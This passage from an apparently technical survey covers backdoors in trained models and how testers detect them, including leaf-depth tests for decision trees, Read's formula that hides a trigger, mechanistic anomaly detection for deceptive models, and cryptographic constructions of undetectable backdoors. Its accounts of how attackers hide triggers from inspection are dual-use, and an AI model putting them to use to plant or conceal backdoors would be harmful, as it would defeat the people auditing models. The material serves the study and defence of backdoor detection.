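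Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable for polynomials because the Schwartz–Zippel bound has no equivalent over the real numbers for functions that are only approximately equal. The polynomial $(1 - |x|^2)^2$ in 100 variables equals 1 at the centre of the unit ball but is within 0.01 of zero on more than 99% of the ball. A function that returns zero everywhere could therefore be an accurate version of either this polynomial or the constant zero, and testing random points cannot determine whether the correct value at the centre is 1 or 0.

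A tester can use a local mitigator as a runtime test by comparing the corrected answer with the function's own. But Christiano and colleagues point out that runtime detection amounts to predicting the unaltered function's exact answer at the given input, while a mitigator only has to be accurate on average. If the labels are noisy, the corrected answer may differ from the function's even without a backdoor, and in that case it is safer to use the corrected answer than to raise an alarm.

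### Averaging over nearby inputs

A tester can also query points close to the suspect input and average the answers. In their earlier work on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this method for functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The tester runs the function a constant number of times, adding fresh Gaussian noise of size σ to the input each time, and returns the average. Two inputs much closer together than σ then get almost the same output, whatever function the attacker delivered. An applicant could no longer change the result much by adjusting the last few digits of a loan request.

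This part of the guarantee requires no assumptions about the target. The averaged function remains accurate only under a *smoothness assumption*, which is that the target and the input distribution change little over distances of about σ. Otherwise, averaging blurs real differences. A tester can check accuracy afterwards on labelled data.

A majority vote over nearby inputs fails for the 64-bit program because its target function isn't smooth. Only one number in seven is divisible by 7, so the vote returns 0 everywhere and is wrong at every multiple of 7. A tester who knows only that the target checks divisibility by some number from 2 to 10 can instead add random multiples of 2,520 to the trigger, staying within 64 bits. Every number from 2 to 10 divides 2,520, so these additions never change the right answer. The program will almost certainly return 1 on the new inputs, which shows that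 the 0 it returns at the trigger is wrong.

Smoothness doesn't fix another weakness of averaging, which is that an attacker can plan around any radius the tester fixes in advance. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) describes two versions for classifiers, both of which need such a radius. One flags an input if its neighbours get a different answer, and the other replaces the answer with the neighbours' majority vote. For example, the attacker can change the answers throughout a ball around the trigger. If ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a ball in 99 dimensions, a ball of half the radius contains at most a fraction $2^{-99}$ of them, so the function's measured accuracy would not suffer. A larger σ protects against larger changes but makes the averaged function less accurate.

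Random self-reduction avoids this because it spreads its queries over the whole input space. To corrupt the answers to those queries, an attacker would have to corrupt a substantial share of all answers, which ordinary accuracy tests would detect.

A tester who knows where a trigger has to appear can use a simpler defence. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues consider a backdoor that checks for a digital signature in the last part of the input. Overwriting that part with random bits before each run disables the backdoor, but also erases any useful information there.

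### Recognising that the method does not apply

Most functions have no known self-reduction. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that choosing queries is hardly better than drawing random examples when the function's values are set by coin tosses. They do not describe in general which functions allow mitigation, and they leave open whether broad families of real data qualify. Their proofs also assume that inputs follow a known, uniform distribution, which is not true of loan applications or English sentences.

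A tester can check for linear structure by drawing random $u$ and $v$ and comparing $f^*(u) + f^*(v)$ with $f^*(u+v)$. If the function differs from a linear one on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, this check fails at most $3\varepsilon$ of the time. The check fails about 32% of the time for the program that tests divisibility by 7, so two-query correction is unsuitable there. For polynomials, the tester can query one extra point on each line and see whether it fits the curve through the others.

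Disagreement among the corrected answers can reveal a wrong assumption about the target or the error rate. If the target is linear and ε is at most 1%, each answer is wrong with probability at most 2%, so in a hundred independent draws, about two answers or fewer should disagree with the majority. Ten or more would disagree less than once in 10,000 sets of a hundred draws. If thirty disagree, the target is probably not linear or the function is wrong far more often than the tester assumed. In either case, the majority answer has no guarantee of being correct, and the tester shouldn't use it to accept or reject the input.

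Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the corrected answers only describe the regular function nearest to the one being tested. If the tested function computes the wrong linear rule everywhere, the corrected answers will all agree on that rule, and only trusted labels can reveal the error. Like relearning, correction also removes deliberate exceptions, such as one blocked card number.

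## Checking a suspect input by how its output is computed

Relearning and self-correction both require running the function on other inputs to work out what the target would return at the suspect input. A tester with white-box access can instead run the function on the suspect input alone and examine the steps that lead to the answer. An attacker who changes a function at one input usually has to add code that matters at that input and hardly anywhere else. Christiano and colleagues call a test *mechanistic* if it exploits the function's structure in this way. Their main example is a test for decision trees.

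### Counting the checks in a decision tree

A decision tree checks one bit of the input, goes left on 0 and right on 1, checks another bit, and continues until it reaches a *leaf*, which holds the answer. The size $s$ of a tree is its number of leaves. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits the tree checks on the way to it. If all inputs are equally likely, each check of a new bit halves the share of inputs that continue along a given path, so a leaf at depth $k$ receives a share $2^{-k}$ of all inputs.

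The tester follows the suspect input to its leaf, counts the depth $k$, and rejects if

$$2^{-k} \;\leq\; \frac{\delta}{s}$$

This test wins the detection game with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever ε is below $\delta^2/s^2$.

For trees with at most 1,000 leaves on 40-bit inputs and δ = 0.01, the threshold $\delta/s$ is $10^{-5}$. Since $2^{-16}$ is slightly above this and $2^{-17}$ is below it, the tester rejects at depth 17 or more. The guarantee holds for ε below $10^{-10}$, so it covers an attacker who changes the answer on up to 109 of the 1.1 trillion inputs.

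Suppose the target sends the trigger to a leaf at depth 10. The attacker can change the answer at the trigger alone by replacing this leaf with a chain of 30 further checks, one for each remaining bit. Most inputs that enter the chain leave it after one or two checks with their old answer, and only the trigger passes every check. The change adds just 30 leaves to the tree, but it puts the trigger's leaf at depth 40, so the tester rejects the trigger.

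### Why the attacker cannot avoid a deep leaf

The proof shows that rearranging the tree more cleverly would not help. A leaf is *deep* if the test rejects inputs that reach it. At most a fraction $\delta/s$ of inputs reach each deep leaf, and a tree has at most $s$ leaves, so at most a fraction $\delta$ of inputs reach a deep leaf. The test therefore wrongly rejects an ordinary input to the target with probability at most $\delta$. In the example, this limit is $1000 \times 2^{-17}$, or 0.76%.

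The attacker fixed the target before the random draw of the trigger, so the trigger also reaches a deep leaf of $f$ with probability at most δ. Assume that it reaches a leaf of $f$ that is not deep, at depth $k$, and let $k^*$ be the depth of the leaf it reaches in $f^*$. The two trees give opposite answers at the trigger, and each gives the same answer to every input that reaches the same leaf. They therefore disagree on every input that accompanies the trigger to both leaves. An input does so if it matches the trigger on all the bits that either path checks, and there are at most $k + k^*$ of these. So

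$$2^{-(k+k^*)} \;\leq\; \Pr\left[\text{input reaches both leaves}\right] \;\leq\; \varepsilon$$

Two shallow leaves would overlap on too many inputs. Here $2^{-k}$ is above $\delta/s$ and ε is below $\delta^2/s^2$. Dividing the second bound by the first gives $2^{-k^*} < \delta/s$, so the trigger's leaf in the altered tree is deep and the tester rejects.

If the functions differ at only one of the $2^{40}$ inputs, $k + k^*$ is at least 40. A tester who knows this can lower both kinds of error to below 0.1% by rejecting at depth 20 or more.

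The leaf test runs the tree only once, but it requires a rarer trigger than the voting test does. There are fewer than $2^{8315}$ trees of this size on 40 bits, so their VC dimension is at most 8,314. With unlimited computing time, the voting test could therefore guarantee 99% for ε up to about $8 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 800 times the limit for the leaf test.

The remaining misses occur when the trigger happens to reach a deep leaf of the target, because the attacker can then shorten that branch instead of adding a new one. Legitimate exceptions are a problem for this test, as they are for relearning. The payment program needs a long path to refuse its one blocked card, so the test flags that card even in the honest program. If a thief removes the refusal, the path becomes short and the test accepts the card.

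### Why the bits must be independent

The inequality above assumes the uniform distribution. If the bits are independent but not evenly split between 0 and 1, the tester can replace $2^{-k}$ with the actual probability of reaching the leaf, and the proof still works. The proof fails when the bits depend on each other.

For example, suppose the input consists of readings from 100,000 sensors that should all report the same bit, but on every input exactly one sensor, chosen at random, is wrong. The target returns the first sensor's reading. Once the attacker sees the trigger, they find the faulty sensor and make the altered function return its reading. (If the first sensor is the faulty one, any other will do.) The two functions disagree only when one of their two sensors is wrong, which happens on 0.002% of inputs. This is within the limit of $\delta^2/s^2$ for trees with two leaves and δ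 of 0.01. Both trees make a single check, and each leaf receives half of all inputs, so the alteration can't be detected from the depth or probability of the leaf.

This attack would be impossible with uniform inputs, because any two bits would disagree half the time. Real records are more like the sensors, because income, rent and loan amount tend to rise together. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless suspect that similar tests exist for other functions that are constant on large pieces of the input space, perhaps even when the inputs are not uniform.

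### Functions that a tester can check but nobody can learn

As far as Christiano and colleagues know, it is an open question whether trees of polynomial size can be learned quickly from uniformly random examples. Fast learners do exist that choose their own queries, and a tester who has the tree can answer those queries by running it. Relearning would therefore also work for trees, but much more slowly. Christiano and colleagues use a class of functions with no structure to show that detection can succeed where learning from examples fails altogether.

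The construction uses a *random oracle*, an imaginary public table that assigns an independent coin toss to every string of bits. Each function in the class has an $n$-bit key $K$, and a program evaluates the function at $x$ by looking up the coin toss for $K$ followed by $x$. With $n = 40$ and uniform inputs, any two of these functions almost certainly disagree on between 49.999% and 50.001% of inputs. So the attacker has no legal alteration, and a tester who always accepts wins every game. Theorem 5.3 extends this to other input distributions if ε is small enough.

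A learner who sees only examples is much worse off. The function's known values carry no information about the others unless the learner finds the key, and there are $2^n$ keys to try. The paper's proof instead counts the rules a learner could output. A learner with $1.5^n$ steps can produce fewer than $2^{1.5^n}$ rules, and with overwhelming probability none of them is right on three quarters of the inputs. This count treats the rules as fixed before the coin tosses. A rule that queried the oracle with the right key would be right on every input, so the difficulty of finding the key also matters.

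According to informal notes on the paper titled *backdoors and deceptive alignment*, the comparison gives the tester the function's description, including the key, but gives the learner only samples. A learner who had the description would have nothing left to learn.

Christiano and colleagues find this example unsatisfying because detection is trivial when the attacker has no legal move, so they extend the class by allowing each function one exception. A function's description now consists of a key, a special input, and the output at that input. Under the uniform distribution, the attacker can always keep the key and make the trigger the special input. The tester reads the special input from the description and rejects if it equals the suspect input. This test fails only if the target's own special input is drawn, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The extended class is as hard to learn as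 the original.

They call this second example "somewhat contrived". The description practically labels the trigger, which no real attacker would do. Without the oracle, someone would also have to store a table of all the coin tosses, which for $n = 40$ would have $2^{80}$ entries. They conjecture that a pseudorandom function, a short program whose outputs look random to any fast test, could replace the table. Their proof doesn't carry over directly, because two keys of such a function might produce nearly the same outputs.

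### A formula in which every step looks ordinary

The test is easy for decision trees because the path's depth alone shows how unusual the path is. A Boolean formula, which combines bits through AND, OR and NOT gates, has no single path, so the natural equivalent is to run the formula on the suspect input, note which pattern of 0s and 1s each gate receives, and calculate how often the gate would receive that pattern on random inputs. A very rare pattern would suggest a trigger.

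Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this test. Write $ab$ for "a AND b" and $\vee$ for OR. The target is $f = x_n x_{n-1}$. The altered function works through the bits in order. It starts from $g_1 = x_1$ and computes

$$g_i = (g_{i-1} \vee x_n x_i)\,x_i \qquad \text{for } i = 2, \ldots, n-1$$

Its output is the last of these values, $f^* = g_{n-1}$. For $n = 4$ this is $((x_1 \vee x_4x_2)\,x_2 \vee x_4x_3)\,x_3$. Multiplying out gives $x_1x_2x_3 \vee x_4x_2x_3 \vee x_4x_3$. The middle term is 1 only when the last term is, so we can drop it, which leaves $x_1x_2x_3 \vee x_4x_3$. This function differs from the target $x_4x_3$ only at the input 1110, where the target returns 0 and the altered function returns 1.

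The table lists how many of the 16 possible inputs produce each pattern at each gate. The last column gives the count for the pattern that the gate receives at the trigger.

| Gate | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Pattern at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A = x_4$ AND $x_2$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 01, on 4 of 16 |
| $B = x_1$ OR $A$ | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10, on 6 of 16 |
| $C = B$ AND $x_2$ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 11, on 6 of 16 |
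| $E = x_4$ AND $x_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 01, on 4 of 16 |
| $G = C$ OR $E$ | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10, on 4 of 16 |
| Output $= G$ AND $x_3$ | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11, on 5 of 16 |

Every pattern occurs on at least 2 of the 16 inputs, or 1/8 of them. This minimum holds for formulas of any length. With $n = 64$, the trigger is one input in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, but every gate still receives every pattern on at least 1/8 of inputs.

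The formula hides the trigger by using the same intermediate results for two purposes. When $x_n$ is 1, $C$ and its counterparts in longer formulas copy one of the input bits, so they are 1 half the time. When $x_n$ is 0, they are 1 exactly when all the bits so far are 1. At the trigger they are 1 for the second reason, which is very rare, but the gates receive the same values either way. Looking at all the gates together doesn't solve the problem, because their combined pattern includes the whole input and so is unique for every input.

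An attacker could use this trick for half of all random triggers, those in which exactly one of the last two bits is 1. They can move the trigger to any such input by negating some of the first $n-2$ bits and, if necessary, swapping the last two.

Multiplying out the formula exposes the trigger, because the term $x_1x_2\ldots x_{n-1}$ is 1 at the trigger but on only $1/2^{n-1}$ of random inputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic test for formulas could therefore rewrite the formula before examining it, though they don't give a general method. Multiplying out thirty brackets with two terms each can produce as many as a billion products, so a useful method would have to find the revealing form without writing them all out.

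### Similar tests for neural networks

Researchers have tried the same idea on trained networks under the name *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which checks whether a network's output on a given input comes from its normal internal processes. ARC is interested in such tests partly because they avoid the risk that a relearned copy of a deceptive model is deceptive too. The mechanism a deceptive model uses to detect an opportunity to misbehave should be active at the trigger and inactive on most other inputs.

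Results so far are mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors to flag inputs whose internal features differ substantially from those in a training environment. They tried many kinds of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous inputs well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that the methods may be useful in low-stakes settings but need further advances before higher-stakes use.

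One obstacle is deciding what counts as a mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that current methods for breaking a network into parts identify which features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms in the network's parameters are active. A check based on features alone could miss the trigger in Read's formula, because every intermediate value there is common and only the reason for it is rare.

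*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes a more direct way to examine the parameters. The tester has the trained weights and a set of trusted samples on which the network behaves normally. The tester then uses influence functions, which measure how far the network's behaviour on two samples depends on the same parameters, to estimate whether the network uses the same mechanisms on the suspect input as on the trusted samples. Unlike the leaf test, this method needs trusted samples, and a clean input unlike any of them could also look anomalous.

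### The open question about shallow circuits

For some very simple circuits, a mechanistic test is easy to prove correct. *backdoors and deceptive alignment* considers functions that are a single AND of some input bits or their negations. An AND of $k$ bits is 1 on a fraction $2^{-k}$ of uniform inputs, and any other function in the class disagrees with it on at least half that fraction. If ε is $2^{-20}$, the attacker therefore has to start from an AND of at least 19 bits. Such a target almost certainly returns 0 at the trigger, so the altered function has to return 1. The tester counts the bits and rejects if there are at least 19 and the output is 1. The notes give no result for circuits with more layers, which are the eventual goal.

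Christiano and colleagues ask whether a fast test exists for the class of circuits with polynomial size and *logarithmic depth*, where the longest chain of gates grows only with the logarithm of the input length. These circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, so the class includes Read's example. The cube-root assumption mentioned earlier rules out a fast learner for this class, so PAC learning can't make the voting test fast here. A fast test would make this the first natural class that a tester can defend but no algorithm can learn efficiently.

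The question still appears to be open. Kaneko's 2026 theorem on recovering trigger rules doesn't settle it, because the theorem covers only rules from efficiently learnable classes. For polynomial-size circuits with no limit on depth, cryptographic assumptions rule out every fast test.

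## When obfuscated code defeats every fast test

The cryptographic assumptions that rule out fast tests for general circuits concern functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An attacker can use one such function to keep a trigger secret from someone who reads the whole program, but hiding the existence of the backdoor requires more than that function.

### A visible check with a secret trigger

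Suppose a program takes a 256-bit number and reports whether it is divisible by 7, and an attacker wants a wrong answer at the trigger $x^*$. The simplest way is to write $x^*$ into the code and compare every input with it, but then anyone who reads the code learns the trigger. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about a similar backdoor with a password.

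The attacker can store a hash of the trigger instead. A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns any input into a string of fixed length, here 512 bits, from which nobody knows how to work back to the input. The altered program contains the value $v = H(x^*)$ and computes

$$f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - f(x) & \text{if } H(x) = v \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tester who reads this program will see that something is wrong, because testing divisibility doesn't require a hash function. They can refuse the program, so static detection succeeds. Finding the trigger is infeasible, because as far as anyone knows it would require searching a large part of the $1.2 \times 10^{77}$ possible inputs. Runtime detection is trivial, because the tester only has to hash the suspect input and compare the result with $v$.

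The trigger's secrecy depends on the length of the input. With 64-bit inputs, 10,000 computers that each tried a billion inputs a second would find the trigger within about three weeks.

The tester doesn't know that a trigger exists. There are $2^{512}$ possible values of $v$, and the 256-bit inputs produce at most $2^{256}$ of them. If someone had chosen $v$ by tossing coins, almost certainly no input would match it and the program would never give a wrong answer. The output of a good hash looks random, so no fast algorithm can tell this harmless check from a real one. The tester rejects the program only because honest divisibility programs contain no such check. If they routinely did, finding one would not be evidence of a backdoor.

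### The tools for hiding the check

Christiano and colleagues show in Theorem 5.5 that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. An attacker can then defeat a fast test even when the tester holds the suspect input.

A function $g$ is *one-way* if it is fast to compute, but every polynomial-time algorithm given $g(x)$ for a random $x$ has only a negligible probability of finding an input that $g$ maps to that value. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial $p$, it is smaller than $1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

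One-way functions are enough to build a *pseudorandom function*, a family with one function $C_K$ for each secret key $K$. Anyone with the key can compute $C_K(x)$ quickly, but no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can tell the outputs of $C_K$ from coin tosses, even if it chooses the inputs.

The classic construction, which Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali published in 1986, uses a generator that stretches one random-looking string, called a seed, into two. The key is the seed at the top of a tree. The generator turns it into one seed for the inputs that start with 0 and another for those that start with 1. It then splits each of these in the same way, until every input has its own seed at the bottom of the tree. The function can output the first bit of that seed.

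A pseudorandom function is *puncturable* if the owner of $K$ can produce a reduced key that gives the right answer everywhere except at a chosen input $x^*$. To someone who has only this punctured key, $C_K(x^*)$ must still look like a coin toss. The tree makes puncturing easy. With three-bit inputs and $x^* = 101$, the punctured key consists of the seeds for the branches 0, 11 and 100. These seeds give the answers at four, two and one inputs respectively, which covers every input except 101. For $n$-bit inputs, the punctured key contains $n$ seeds. But the gap in the tree reveals $x^*$, so anyone who could read the punctured key in a program could find the program's trigger.

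An *indistinguishability obfuscator*, usually written iO, is a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that rewrites a circuit as another circuit with the same behaviour. If two circuits have the same size and give the same answer on every input, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell their obfuscated forms apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

This guarantee does not ensure that the obfuscated program hides any particular secret. With unlimited time, an obfuscator could go through all circuits of the given size in a fixed order and output the first one that behaves like the original. Two equivalent circuits would then have the same obfuscated form, even if that form revealed a password. Doing something similar quickly is hard. Jain, Lin and Sahai gave a construction in 2021 that is secure under well-studied hardness assumptions.

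The guarantee also covers only circuits that behave identically. A target function and its altered version disagree at the trigger, so obfuscation alone does not make them indistinguishable, but combining it with the puncturable function does.

### The attack and its proof

The attacker makes all $n$-bit inputs equally likely, draws a key $K$ at random, and takes as the target

$$f = i\mathcal{O}(C_K)$$

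Once the trigger is known, the attacker punctures the key at $x^*$ and writes a program that uses the punctured key, $K_{x^*}$, for every other input. For the trigger itself, the program contains a single stored bit, the opposite of the right answer. The altered function is the obfuscated form of this program:

$$f^* = i\mathcal{O}\left(x \mapsto \begin{cases} C_{K_{x^*}}(x) & \text{if } x \neq x^* \\ 1 - C_K(x^*) & \text{if } x = x^* \end{cases}\right)$$

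The two functions differ only at $x^*$, so their disagreement rate under the uniform distribution is $2^{-n}$. No permitted alteration can have a lower rate, so a stricter limit on ε would not help the tester. The attacker also pads $C_K$ with idle gates because the obfuscator's guarantee applies only to circuits of equal size.

The tester receives either $f$ with a fresh random input $x$ or $f^*$ with $x^*$. Using a *hybrid argument*, Christiano and colleagues turn one pair into the other through a series of small replacements and show that no fast test can detect any of them.

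1. Replace the fresh input $x$ with $x^*$ and keep $f$. As in every detection game, the two pairs have the same distribution, so this step needs no assumption.

2. Replace $f$ with $\tilde f$, which is the obfuscated form of the program with the punctured key and the *right* answer, $C_K(x^*)$, stored for the trigger. This program gives the same answer as $C_K$ on every input, so the obfuscator's guarantee applies. It applies even though the tester knows $x^*$.

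3. Replace the stored bit with its opposite, which turns $\tilde f$ into $f^*$. The behaviour changes here, so the obfuscator's guarantee is of no use. This step relies on puncturing, because someone with only the punctured key cannot tell whether the stored bit is the right one.

The last step follows by contradiction. Suppose a fast test could tell $\tilde f$ from $f^*$. Then someone with the punctured key, the input $x^*$ and a bit that is either $C_K(x^*)$ or a coin toss could store the bit in the program, obfuscate the result and run the test on it. A coin toss equals the right answer half the time, so they would get half of the test's advantage, which is still enough to distinguish $C_K(x^*)$ from a coin toss. This would contradict the security of the puncturable function. The obfuscator has to be efficient, since otherwise this procedure would not run in polynomial time.

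Let α be the largest advantage that a fast test can have against the obfuscator, and β the largest advantage in telling $C_K(x^*)$ from a coin toss with the punctured key. Adding up the steps, the tester wins the detection game with probability at most

$$\frac12 + \frac{\alpha}{2} + \beta$$

Both α and β are negligible, so for any polynomial $p$, no polynomial-time test can win with probability $\frac12 + 1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough.

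### Time is the only obstacle

A tester with unlimited time wins almost every game against the same attacker, because a disagreement rate of $2^{-n}$ is far below $1/d$. With 256-bit inputs and obfuscated programs of up to a trillion bits, the voting test's failure rate is below $10^{-63}$.

Against this particular attacker, the tester could also search all $2^{256}$ keys for one that reproduces the program's answers on a few thousand random inputs, then compare that key's answer at the suspect input with the program's. This search would be feasible with 64-bit keys, so the theorem's protection, like the hash's, depends on $n$ being large.

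A result of this kind must rest on some unproven assumption. If P equaled NP, a fast algorithm could find a small circuit to fit any set of examples. General circuits would then be efficiently learnable, and the voting test would run in polynomial time.

### An honest target that looks just as strange

In the hash example, the altered program contained something an honest one would not, but here the target is itself an obfuscated pseudorandom function. A tester who rejected every obfuscated program would also reject every target and win exactly half the games.

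This is the result's main limitation, because the function a user wants may be readable when it is honest. A tester can then refuse any code they can't read. For example, someone who orders a divisibility program can insist on clear source code, and an attacker who obfuscates the altered version will fail that test. But the tester will also turn away honest suppliers who obfuscate their code. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers of machine-learning models have good reasons to do this, because readable weights can expose trade secrets and parts of the training data.

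A tester can sometimes catch a backdoor even when the honest function is obfuscated. If every divisibility program were obfuscated, for example, the tester could still relearn the divisor from random examples, without reading the code, and use it to check the suspect input. The attack in Theorem 5.5 works because the target's answers at other inputs give a fast tester no usable information about its answer at the trigger.

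Without a suspect input, that tester would still have to find the trigger. Obfuscation alone can make static detection infeasible, even for a target that everyone understands.

### Backdoors that defeat static tests

Goldwasser and colleagues proved the first general theorem about static detection in 2022. If one-way functions exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to the model produced by any training procedure so that no polynomial-time tester with black-box access can distinguish the backdoored model from the original. The construction is the signature check described earlier, which is related to the hash check. The attacker can obtain any output they want by changing at most $n+1$ bits of an input, where $n$ is the length of the signature.

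Anyone who sees the hash program's trigger once can reuse it, but a signature is valid for only one message, and even someone who has seen many altered inputs cannot produce a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*. They first describe a cruder version of the backdoor that checks whether the input satisfies $n$ parity conditions. A random input passes with probability $2^{-n}$, so random tests are just as likely to miss the backdoor, but anyone who reads the conditions can satisfy them.

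Further training doesn't necessarily remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every neural network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves unchanged. But a tester who has the code and recognises the signature check can still use that check as a perfect runtime test.

Kalavasis and colleagues hide the check from readers of the code. In their theorem, a supplier converts every trained network into a circuit, obfuscates it, and converts it back into a network. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a resulting network with a backdoor from one without, even given all the weights.

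Like the hash example, the proof relies on uncertainty about whether a trigger exists. It starts with an honest circuit and adds a check against a random string that, almost certainly, no input can match. The circuit's behaviour stays the same, so the obfuscator hides the addition. The proof then replaces the random string with a pseudorandom generator's output from a secret seed. No fast algorithm can distinguish the two strings, but an input that contains the seed now passes the check.

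The attacker needs a generator that draws puzzles at random and makes nearly all of them hard. A single fixed puzzle would not be enough, because for any puzzle with a solution, there is a fast tester with that solution already written into it. The key in Theorem 5.5 is random for the same reason, since a tester that happened to have the key written into it would win.

The attacker in this construction can slightly change each number in any input and bring the output very close to a chosen value. A signature again makes the backdoor non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models, assuming that someone can hide a string of bits in the wording of a prompt, but that version is replicable.

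In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues judged that indistinguishability obfuscation's guarantees were too weak to make a backdoor undetectable to a tester who has the model's weights. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing obfuscated backdoored models with honest models that, in their setting, are also obfuscated.

### Undetectability without obfuscation

For some simple networks, the attacker needs no obfuscator. Goldwasser and colleagues consider *random Fourier features*, a method that computes cosines of randomly weighted sums of the input and trains only the weights that combine these cosines into an answer:

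$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The attacker draws the vectors $g_i$ from a distribution with a secret pattern and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. Adding a secret vector to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. Anyone who could tell these $g_i$ from honest ones could also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged.

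This backdoor is replicable, since anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Keeping the key secret may not help its owner much. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial changes that outdo the backdoor's.

In that paper, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove a theorem for deeper networks that meet the following conditions:

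- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, which shrinks $n$ numbers to $m$, and training leaves this matrix unchanged.
- The remaining layers are *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range.

The attacker changes only how the first matrix is drawn, and obtains a secret vector $z$ whose entries are all 1 or −1. For any input $x$, the model gives almost the same output at $x + z$ as at $x$. Assuming certain lattice problems are hard, nobody without $z$ can efficiently find even one pair of inputs with outputs anywhere near as close.

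Such collisions matter if a system decides whether two items match by comparing a network's outputs. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa used the backdoor to alter a picture of an ankle boot. The network's outputs for the original and altered pictures were much closer than its outputs for two different ankle boots.

The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This bound holds even for testers with unlimited time. The distance shrinks as the compression $n/m$ grows, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. A fast test can detect some of the difference by summing the squares of the entries in the first matrix, since this sum tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored model. If the matrix shrinks 10,000 numbers to 100, the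 sum averages a million in honest models, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and the backdoor lowers it by about 100. A tester who relied on this sum would be right roughly 51% of the time.

This backdoor can escape even a tester who can search through every input, because honest models of this type also contain close pairs. The attacker generates the model in a way that lets them know where one of these pairs is. By contrast, a long enough search would expose the signature and obfuscation backdoors, because they change the function's behaviour at inputs where an honest model would be right.

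The theorems differ in what counts as an honest model and in what the attacker gains:

| Theorem | Honest functions | What the tester may examine | What the attacker can do | Which tests fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Obfuscated pseudorandom functions | Code and suspect input | Change the answer at one random input | Polynomial-time |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any trained model | Answers to queries | Change the answer by altering a few bits of an input | Polynomial-time |
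| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Certain networks with one hidden layer | All weights and training data | Flip the answer by adding a secret vector | Polynomial-time |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated neural networks | All weights | Choose the output by altering an input slightly | Polynomial-time |
| Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | All weights | Find pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs | All, up to a small advantage |

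Only Theorem 5.5 is about runtime detection. It implies a static result for its own functions, since a tester who can't detect the alteration when given the trigger can't detect it without the trigger. A static result doesn't imply a runtime one, because a model that passes every static test may still be detectable from its behaviour on a particular input. A defence such as averaging over nearby inputs can also disable a small perturbation without detecting anything.

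### Are these constructions too contrived to matter?

The usual objection is that nobody would encounter such functions in practice. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa say obfuscation-based backdoors are far from practical because of their computational overhead, and object that even the honest models in that setting must contain obfuscated circuits. Christiano and colleagues agree that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their own construction.

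They reply that a trained network may well be obfuscated in a looser sense. Its millions or billions of weights weren't written for people to read, and working out what they do is its own research field. Examining the network may therefore help a tester no more than examining an obfuscated circuit would.

The comparison holds only in part. A secure obfuscator defeats every fast algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet. A trained network is hard to read with present methods, but no theorem rules out better ones. An efficient algorithm also found the network from examples, whereas no efficient algorithm can learn the target in Theorem 5.5, a pseudorandom function, that way. So a tester has some reason to hope that relearning will predict an honest network's answers, though it may take as much computation as the original training.

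The objection is weaker against an attacker who edits a model directly. Signature checks take far less computation than obfuscation, and planting a backdoor in a random first layer only requires drawing the random numbers differently. Researchers have also built backdoors for practical image classifiers. Some are provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions, while for others there is only experimental evidence that they survive existing defences.

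The theorem of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa comes closest to ordinary deep learning, but its conditions exclude most networks in use. It doesn't cover networks whose first layer is trained, as it usually is. Ordinary ReLUs also violate its bi-Lipschitz condition, because they turn all negative values into zero and so can map distant points to the same output. The theorem does allow "leaky" ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. It is not known whether comparable backdoors can exist in networks where every layer is trained.

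If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast runtime test works for every program, so a supplier who offers such a test must be relying on some restriction on honest models or on attackers. A buyer should ask what that restriction is and whether it holds for the model in question.

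## Using knowledge of how the function was trained

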